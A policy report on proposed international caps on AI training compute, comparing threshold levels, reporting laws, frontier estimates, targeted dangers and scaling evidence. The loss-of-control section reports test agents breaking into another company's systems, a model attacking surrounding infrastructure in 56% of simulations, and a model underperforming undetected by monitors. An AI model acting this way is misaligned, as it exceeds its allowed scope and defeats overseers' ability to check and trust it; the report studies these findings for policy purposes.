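# Where to Set an International Cap on AI Training Compute

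## What a training-compute cap is and what levels have been proposed

A training-compute cap limits how much arithmetic anyone may use to train an AI model. Under an international cap, states would agree on a number, forbid training runs above it on their own territory, and check that the other parties do the same. Most people who propose such a cap want to keep anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. They limit compute because inspectors can count it before training, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained. The proposed caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and the largest training run with a public estimate falls within that range.

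The idea of a cap took shape in 2023. In March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter, described in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, asking AI companies to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's leading model, so the letter defined its limit by reference to an existing product. Later that year, Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture drafted a treaty that instead set the limit as an amount of training compute.

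### What the number counts

A modern AI model is a neural network, in effect a very long list of numbers (its parameters) that a computer adjusts step by step until the network's outputs fit the training data. Each step consists of additions and multiplications, each of which is a floating-point operation (FLOP). Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run, measured in FLOP. The speed of chips and clusters is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

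A rule can limit the total computation used in training or the computing speed of the hardware an actor owns. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calls these "FLOP caps" and "hardware caps." In its example of a hardware cap, a limit of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s would let an actor own five of Nvidia's H100 chips or sixteen of the older A100s. Some proposals combine the two, because an actor with few enough unmonitored chips would need years to exceed the limit on total computation.

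Drafters also have to define a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters. This draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest part of training, in which the model learns general patterns from huge datasets. Post-training is any later training, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The draft counts any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training and applies a separate, lower limit to it. Without a rule like this, a developer could keep improving an old model that was trained with far more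 compute than the cap allows.

Definitions like these change the count considerably. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, counts every computation that could have affected the finished model, including data preparation and fine-tuning. If a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), its count includes the larger model's training. Aguirre's count excludes trial models that people examined and discarded. Scher and colleagues treat a large search over training settings as a training run in its own right if it updates parameters.

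Two caps with the same figure can also differ in how they count operations at different levels of precision. Chips can represent each number with 32, 16 or 8 bits, and fewer bits make arithmetic faster but coarser. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Scher and colleagues use either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so every 8-bit operation counts in full. Both drafts set their cap at 10^24, but if one converts by bit length, four 8-bit operations equal one 32-bit operation, and Miotti's cap would allow an 8-bit run four times as large as Scher and colleagues' cap would.

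### From FLOP to chips, time and money

The conversion is one multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Cluster sizes are usually given in H100s, chips that perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and about twice as many at 8 bits. Sixteen H100s running at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, since the doubled speed and the 50% utilisation cancel out. They reach 10^22 FLOP in roughly a week and 10^24 in 730 days, the figure in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion note to the draft.

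According to Scher and colleagues, sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a small firm or a university department could afford. At that price, 100,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days, would cost about $3 billion.

| Training compute | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s | Rental cost, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 1 week | 2 minutes | $10,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 3 hours | $1 million |
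| 10^25 FLOP | 20 years | 28 hours | $10 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 200 years | 12 days | $100 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2,000 years | 4 months | $1 billion |

The cost column scales up a single MIRI estimate, based on October 2025 rental prices, that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. The estimate leaves out salaries, data and the many experiments that precede a large run. The times are also idealised, since nobody would spread a run of 10^22 FLOP over 100,000 chips for two minutes. The table does fairly show how far apart the proposals are. A run at a cap of 10^24 FLOP costs about as much as a house in an expensive city, while only a handful of companies and states could pay for a run that reaches 10^27.

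### Caps and reporting thresholds

A training-compute cap forbids training a model with more than a set amount of compute. The compute figures now in law are reporting thresholds, not caps. Developers may train above them but must meet certain duties if they do.

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". The developer may contest that presumption. Otherwise it must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents, but it may keep training and selling the model throughout. The Commission can change the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that some analysts have recommended raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically afterwards.

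In the United States, the threshold is 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above that level. It also imposed reporting duties on cloud companies that hosted clusters with fast networking and more than 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits). President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations to define the frontier models whose developers must make disclosures and report incidents. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as the emerging standard for additional scrutiny and adds that the figure should rise over time so that it applies to only a few systems. Thresholds already in law may influence later negotiations.

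Proposals for an international cap usually set a lower threshold where oversight begins and a higher one where training is prohibited. Miotti's treaty would allow systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, subject to regulation that includes security requirements and outside audits. Scher and colleagues would let anyone train below 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would have to declare the run, hand over code and data for review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. Aguirre would require reports from 10^25 FLOP and prohibit training at 10^27.

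### Where the largest runs stand

Whether a cap is low or high depends on how much compute developers already use. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation. It estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. That is a 25-fold increase in 28 months, or a doubling about every six months, which matches the growth rate given in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

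As of October 2026, there seems to be no public estimate of the training compute of that year's leading closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The closest hint is in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written by members of a research group that favours a pause. It says that a model significantly beyond Astra's scale would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. On the assumptions of the worked example, 200,000 H100s perform about 10^27 FLOP in two months. The remark is therefore consistent with a frontier in the high 10^26s, but it is nearly as consistent with other levels, because the article does not specify which chips it means or how far beyond Astra.

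A firmer number is hard to give for several reasons. Developers mostly keep their training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it from reports of the cluster's size and the run's length, and have to guess the utilisation. Guessing 50% when the true figure is 30% inflates the estimate by two thirds. Legal reporting requirements don't yet solve this, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no regime has an independent technical means of checking the compute that developers report. With compute doubling every six months, even a perfect estimate would be too low by a factor of four a year later.

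The word "frontier" can also refer to either capability or training compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and describe both as near the frontier, meaning the frontier of capability. But gpt-oss-120B took only about a hundredth of the compute of Grok 4. A cap can therefore be far below the largest training runs and only slightly below those of some capable models.

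### The proposed levels

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements on AI and finds that only four name a compute threshold. The others deal with verification and leave the level open. The four are the drafts by Aguirre and by Scher and colleagues; *A Narrow Path* (2025), a longer plan by Miotti and others; and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, which argues for compute thresholds as an indirect but measurable proxy for risk. The table adds Miotti's 2023 treaty. It takes its figures for *A Narrow Path* and for Al Ramiah and colleagues from Koopmanschap and Barten, and uses Epoch AI's estimates where the last column compares a cap with GPT-4 or Grok 4.

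| Proposal | Date | Training prohibited above | Duties begin at | Position relative to the frontier when proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | Below: a twentieth of GPT-4 |
| Aguirre | March 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Above: larger than any model then trained, by Aguirre's account |
| *A Narrow Path* | April 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Above: twice Grok 4, which followed in July |
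| Al Ramiah and colleagues | June 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | none listed | Below: a fiftieth of Grok 4, which followed in July |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | November 2025 | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training of older models | 10^22 FLOP | Below: a five-hundredth of Grok 4, a quarter of DeepSeek-R1 |

The first and last rows both list a cap of 10^24, but that cap was much stricter in 2025 than in 2023 because the largest runs had grown about 25-fold in between. Miotti's name is on both a 10^24 and a 10^27 proposal, two years apart. The choice between the low group and the high group depends on whether drafters give more weight to the chance that danger is already near or to what would be lost by stopping ordinary progress.

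None of these numbers is meant to be permanent. Miotti's treaty provides for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, on the expectation that better algorithms will require lowering it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the agreement's technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that proved safe. Scher and colleagues also provide for exemptions, for instance for self-driving cars and medical technology, which could allow supervised runs above 10^24.

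Aguirre's draft also caps speed. It would forbid anyone from running a model at more than 10^20 FLOP/s, however little compute went into its training, to limit how much thinking a system can do per second. *A Narrow Path* sets a speed limit ten times lower. Scher and colleagues apply their limit to hardware, requiring any cluster with more capacity than sixteen H100s to sit in a declared and monitored facility. They chose that size because, as the worked example shows, a hidden cluster just below it would need two years to reach the training cap.

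Some proposals for a halt don't set a FLOP figure. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired" pause of about ten years. Wesley Holliday, a co-author, told Nautilus that chip makers would stop producing chips that can train new models and would instead produce chips that can only run existing ones. The ceiling would then be whatever developers had trained when the pause began.

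The high caps now leave less room above the largest training runs. When Aguirre wrote, every model had been trained with less than 10^27 FLOP. If the compute used in the largest runs kept doubling every six months after Grok 4, it passed that level around the beginning of 2026, and a cap of 10^27 would now be below the frontier. Nobody outside the companies can confirm whether this happened.

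## Which danger the cap is meant to prevent

The proposed caps differ a thousandfold partly because their drafters want to prevent different things. A cap prevents a dangerous capability only if nobody can develop it with the compute the cap allows. A cap at the level of today's largest training runs might be low enough if no model has the capability yet, but would come too late if current models already have it.

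Developers' own tests give the best evidence of which capabilities exist. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two danger levels, High and the more dangerous Critical, for a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is similar. These ratings determine which safeguards a model needs, not how much compute a developer may use. Each company grades its own models, though outside evaluators check some of the grades.

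### Biological and chemical weapons

One of MIRI's reasons for a low cap is the danger that AI will substantially help novices make biological weapons. It noted in 2025 that AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule this out for their models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also thinks that biological risks may soon follow the cyber risks that models already pose, but he doesn't ask for a cap. He would use a compute threshold only to decide which models independent experts must test for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block any model that posed an unacceptable risk.

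Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish help for novices with known weapons from help for experts with new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines CB-1 capability as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 capability as the ability to replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. OpenAI draws nearly the same line between its High and Critical levels.

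Both companies say their current models have reached the lower level but not the higher one. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) places the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) rates that model High but not Critical. The table gives Astra's results on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI trains its models to decline some of these questions, so the figures in brackets count refusals as correct answers. Where OpenAI also tested a version without refusal training, the table gives the better score.

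| Test | Level it informs | OpenAI's bar | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | High | 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 56% (63%) |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | High | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41% (45%) |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | High | 80%, the experts' consensus score | 63% (90%) |
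| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | High | 36%, the 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48% (63%) |
| Predicting which variants of a viral shell assemble | Critical | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which animals' cells bat coronaviruses can enter | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predicting mutations in a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | 12.58 |

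Astra meets three of the four thresholds for a High rating, but it meets the one for hands-on knowledge only if refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI therefore calls the rating precautionary and says laboratory studies might change it.

The one randomised laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that AI models help novices produce a virus. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave some of 153 novices access to AI models and the rest only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus in the laboratory. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group finished the core tasks, a difference well within chance. With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

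The judgement that no model has reached the higher level is also tentative. OpenAI describes its four bars for Critical as preliminary, and it used a survey of only 14 outside experts to help set three of them. Anthropic holds its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model. In *Review of the CB risk determination*, outside reviewers urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and run more tests with human participants.

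If the ratings are right, a cap at today's frontier is too late to keep novices from getting help with known weapons, but it might still prevent expert-level help with new ones.

Biological models may also need a lower cap of their own. Models that learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text can be useful with far less training compute than a chatbot. President Biden's rescinded executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. At the rental prices used earlier, a run of that size costs about $100,000. Every cap proposed so far would allow it, although the draft by Scher and colleagues would require inspectors to approve it first.

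A separate cap at that level would also limit protein predictions that help researchers develop medicines. Like any limit on single training runs, it would not cover the combination of a small specialist model and a large general one, which may be more dangerous together than either is alone. In the test on viruses that infect bacteria, for example, OpenAI gave Astra several biological-sequence models to use as tools.

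### Cyberattack

Of the dangers a cap might target, this is the one developers have come closest to saying their models already pose. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Amodei regards the model as proof that AI is now a tool of national strategic consequence, and he again proposes testing, with a power to block release.

OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named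 Astra as its first Critical model. It had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity only in February.

OpenAI's standard tests were too easy or too familiar for Astra. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different published flaw from memory instead. OpenAI then built a test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two unreported flaws during the test.

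OpenAI's strongest evidence comes from longer trials on real software, in which its experts supervised for safety but gave no hints. Astra had web access and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. It took 29 hours to break out of the protections of a browser version that lacked some of the usual defences, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

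The security firm Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and some of its attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI's own trials covered one browser and one operating system, which is weak evidence for "many" critical systems. Astra is clearly a large step up from Sol, but whether it meets the wording of the Critical level is less clear. Anthropic sees no indication that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities, although the model performs at least as well as Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test Anthropic reports for it.

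If OpenAI is right and negotiators set the cap at Astra's training compute, Astra would still exist unless the agreement also dealt with existing models. Every other developer could lawfully train a model of the same size, and better algorithms would soon let some of them train more capable models with the same compute. The cap would block only training runs larger than Astra's. To keep Astra's cyber abilities from spreading to more developers, the cap would have to be well below Astra's training compute and fall over time as algorithms improve.

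Developers can also reduce the danger of misuse by restricting who can use a capability. OpenAI gives approved defenders a more permissive version of Astra through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, this version completed 92% of requests to build a proof-of-concept attack, against 2.4% under the ordinary safeguards. Defenders use this ability to find out which flaws to fix first, so a cap low enough to prevent it would also deprive defenders. But access controls can fail. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, leaving other safeguards to catch the rest. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can no longer control who uses them.

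### Automated AI research

AI systems that do AI research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. Largely because of this prospect, employees of AI companies recently published an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier development. Fist, Khan and colleagues answered the letter for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. If pacing becomes necessary, they want governments to define the point at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Past that point, their plan would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI, but it wouldn't cap training compute.

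Anthropic asks whether a model could replace its research scientists and engineers, and whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. It answers no to both for Opus 5.5, which it describes as far from able to replace its researchers. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release. Anthropic reports that outside testing agreed with its conclusion.

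OpenAI places Astra below High in this category. OpenAI's most realistic test consists of 41 bugs from its own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below OpenAI's threshold for High. In other tests, Astra had to speed up the training of a small language model or improve an existing model, using a single H100 chip. OpenAI notes that success at that scale doesn't show that a model can design and carry out a frontier training run.

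These findings rest heavily on the companies' own judgement. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, examined Anthropic's earlier finding that its model Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR observed that Opus 4.6 had mastered most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic also changed how it defines its thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons in its August *Risk Report* (2026). An international cap tied to a company's definitions would change whenever the company revised them, so negotiators would need their own definitions.

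### Loss of control to superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion that powerful cyberweapons are a minor problem next to superintelligence. People decide what nuclear weapons do, whereas a superintelligent system could pursue its own goals and overpower any state's security forces. Miotti sees no technical solution in sight, because companies are learning to control AI far more slowly than AI's abilities are growing. If he is right, safeguards on how customers use a model can't replace a limit on training, because the danger comes from the model itself. In 2025, a call to prohibit superintelligence drew support from people as politically far apart as Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

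Amodei also takes the danger seriously, but he compares current models to aircraft, which regulators test and can ground. He says that more powerful systems may one day look more like nuclear material, and he would wait until then to consider stricter measures. Miotti objects that the resources needed to build superintelligence are shrinking, and that within a few years they could be too small for anyone to monitor.

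No developer claims to have built superintelligence, and in 2025 MIRI judged that frontier models weren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense. The evidence since then is about whether models stay within the limits people set, which bears on whether a more capable model would be safe but not on how close anyone is to building superintelligence. Agents in one of OpenAI's cyber tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a simulation to see whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure when a task was very hard. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that an absence of failures in tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. It also found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. Anthropic has raised its estimate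 of the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against human intentions from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cyber tests.

Countries that wait for superintelligence to appear before restricting AI development would act too late. Automated AI research could serve as an earlier tripwire, a capability whose arrival triggers restrictions before the main danger appears. Companies intend to reach it before superintelligence and use it to build stronger systems, and OpenAI has said it plans to have a "true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". Developers can also test for automated AI research now, though imperfectly, while nobody can test for superintelligence.

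The stronger argument is that automated research could undermine the cap itself. A compute cap limits capability only while the methods for turning compute into capability improve slowly. MIRI's plan therefore restricts research on better algorithms as well as large training runs. Automated research is a particular concern in the plan because the research restrictions would be harder to verify once many people had AI that could do the work. A program doing the work of a hundred human researchers might need only some chips, without the offices and payroll that make a laboratory easier to detect.

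Fist and colleagues are less sure that the tripwire should trigger a halt. They find good evidence of progress towards full automation, but think it is much less clear how far automation would speed up AI progress or create severe risks. They also aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, since governments might regulate badly. If running experiments takes far more time than thinking of them, a model could do most of a researcher's job without speeding up progress much. The disagreement depends on how much automating research speeds up progress. One of the few public measurements is Anthropic's finding that its own pace hasn't doubled, but this describes one company's models in 2026, and the concern is about later ones.

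A cap meant to prevent automated research would probably have to be lower than one meant only to prevent superintelligence, because automated research presumably takes less compute, though nobody knows how much less.

### Economic disruption and any advance past the frontier

A cap could also aim to stop AI from improving at all. MIRI gives the example of someone who worries about job loss and thinks even a small improvement on current models could have a large effect. OpenAI's framework has no category for economic harm, but a cap with this aim wouldn't require one, because any model better than the current best would already be too capable.

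Amodei also worries about jobs and thinks there is a decent chance of large and lasting losses. He proposes other remedies: wage insurance, tax incentives for keeping staff, retraining and, if the losses prove permanent, income support. Fist and colleagues fear that disruption will provoke a backlash and lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. A cap would be an incomplete remedy because businesses can keep finding new uses for existing models for years, and MIRI's draft lets people go on using those models.

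MIRI mainly wants to ensure that nobody ever trains a superintelligence or another unacceptably dangerous AI. It hopes that AI only becomes that dangerous somewhere above the level of the best existing models but doesn't know how far above, so it recommends keeping new models below today's frontier as a precaution. Someone who wants no further advance because of job loss would also choose a low cap, so the two positions could look identical when an agreement begins. But if research later showed that somewhat stronger models were safe, MIRI's reasoning would support raising the cap, and the concern about job loss would not.

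Even the strictest proposed cap, MIRI's, would prevent any advance in AI only if the accompanying restrictions on research worked or the agreement kept lowering the cap. The models near the frontier of capability that took the least compute to train, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, used only four or five times as much as MIRI's cap of 10^24 allows. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, developers could match those models under the cap in roughly a year and a half, and then surpass them.

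## How well training compute predicts dangerous capability

A compute cap helps only if the models people train below it are less dangerous than the models it prevents. Nobody has directly measured how a model's danger varies with its training compute. The case for a link is that more compute reduces a model's errors in predicting text, fewer errors bring better test scores, and better scores go with a greater ability to do harm. Researchers have measured the first of these steps precisely but have hardly measured the last. Developers also keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same compute.

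### From compute to prediction error

During pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, by giving each possible token a probability. Researchers score the model on text held back from training. They average the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. This average is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

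Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI tied loss to compute in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models over a wide range of sizes and found that loss falls along a smooth curve, a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Because the exponent is so small, ten times the compute cuts the loss by only about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

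Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

Training compute, measured in floating-point operations, is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. More compute can lower a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text, but only to a floor, because text is partly unpredictable. If a developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more data, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above that floor. Most laboratories weren't dividing it well before DeepMind's Chinchilla. That model, with 70 billion parameters, beat the company's 280-billion-parameter Gopher with about the same compute because it was trained on far more text.

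These results are old, but companies still train a series of small models, fit the curve and use it to predict a large model's loss before they pay to train it. The prediction holds as long as the algorithms and the quality of the data stay the same. Chinchilla, for example, outperformed Gopher with about the same compute because its training recipe was better. MIRI therefore thinks scaling laws can't currently forecast progress across the whole field, although they might give solid predictions if a halt had already frozen algorithms and data.

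### From prediction error to test scores

Interpreting a model's loss requires knowing what models with similar losses can do. The best recent data come from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason step by step effectively. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw striking abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems.

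If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47% over that range. So a small change in loss can separate a chatbot from a system that does original mathematics. Pachocki stresses that it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, went further and said that nobody on Earth had predicted it.

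Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu's *The Direct Approach* (2023) tries to predict dangerous capability from compute without using benchmarks. In its thought experiment, a judge must decide whether a person or a model wrote a text. The lower the model's loss, the more text the judge needs. If the judge still can't tell after reading a text as long as a research project, the model can presumably do the project, and a scaling law can be used to estimate how much compute that takes. This estimate is a rough upper limit, since a model may be able to do a task long before it can imitate people perfectly, but a cap should be based on the smallest amount of compute at which the danger could appear. The method also requires knowing the floor E, and Pachocki says that nobody knows where it is.

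Other researchers predict benchmark scores directly from compute. David Owen of Epoch AI tested this method in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). When he extrapolated to ten times more compute, the typical error was 6 percentage points for an average over many varied tasks and 18 points for individual tasks. A dangerous capability, such as finding flaws in browsers, is more like an individual task than an average, so compute probably predicts it less well than it predicts general ability.

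MIRI cites *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) as an example of compute correlating closely with benchmark performance. The study compared six forecasting methods on 38 openly available models. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from training compute or release date, while others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on human votes, and used that to predict the score. For their forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues chose a method that starts from the release date, which reflects everything that improves with time, including algorithms, data and compute. A cap would limit only compute, so these forecasts can't show how much it would slow progress.

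Individual abilities can also seem to jump. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported tasks on which models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. For example, a model may get more digits of a sum right as it grows, but it scores zero until every digit is right. Giving partial credit makes the curve smooth, which helps forecasters who can measure partial progress. But many dangers are themselves all-or-nothing, such as a cyberattack that usually gains the attacker nothing if its last step fails.

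### From test scores to harm

Test scores can overstate how much a model would help an attacker, or understate how dangerous it would be if someone more skilled used it. MIRI lists several reasons: tests often don't resemble real conditions well, testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and they seldom study what happens when a model works with people or other systems. In biology, scores have overstated the help models give. Models had beaten most virologists on questions about experiments, yet in the one randomised laboratory trial, novices with AI did no better than novices with the internet.

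How well a model performs can depend heavily on its prompting and tools. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that, by the start of 2026, general-purpose agents with little effort put into prompting and tools would solve 54% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, while the best agents would solve 87%. Most of that gap is unrelated to pre-training compute.

Harm also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and how well its targets defend themselves. A model with published parameters and an identical one behind strict access controls have the same training compute but pose different levels of danger. For some harms, training compute hardly matters. In 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended compute thresholds as a way to detect new dangers that might arrive with larger models, but conceded that they do little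 against racial bias or sexual images made without consent. Training compute is also a poor guide to the danger of specialised biological models, which have small training runs.

Training compute probably predicts danger best when the danger comes from broad ability, as with automated research and loss of control to superintelligence. These are the dangers that most supporters of a cap want to prevent, which is a point in favour of using compute. But nobody has observed any cases of them, so no one can fit a curve relating them to compute.

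### How fast algorithms improve

The estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023 on two standard collections of text to estimate how much compute models needed to reach a fixed level of performance. That amount halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. The data cover only pre-training.

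More recent data suggest much faster gains. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 with the models' scores on a general index of capability. He found that the smallest amount of compute known to have reached a given level of capability fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 each year, though he called this a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. After a year of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run of 3 × 10^24 today. At Scher's highest rate, it would match a run of 6 × 10^25.

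The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measure how well models predict text, while Scher measures how little compute developers need to match an ability that others have already reached, including gains from post-training. These followers can copy published methods, train on a stronger model's outputs and aim at benchmarks they already know. If a cap kept anyone from building stronger models, followers would have less to copy, though they could still learn from existing models.

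There is also evidence that small models have gained less from new algorithms than the usual estimate. Ho and colleagues' data imply a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, repeated the key innovations in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, from an older kind of network called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so it helps a large run much more than a small one. If later inventions behave this way, a low cap would also slow progress by reducing the benefit that developers below it get from new algorithms. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of many other innovations depends little on compute, and their experiments leave out the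 post-training and imitation that Scher's figure includes.

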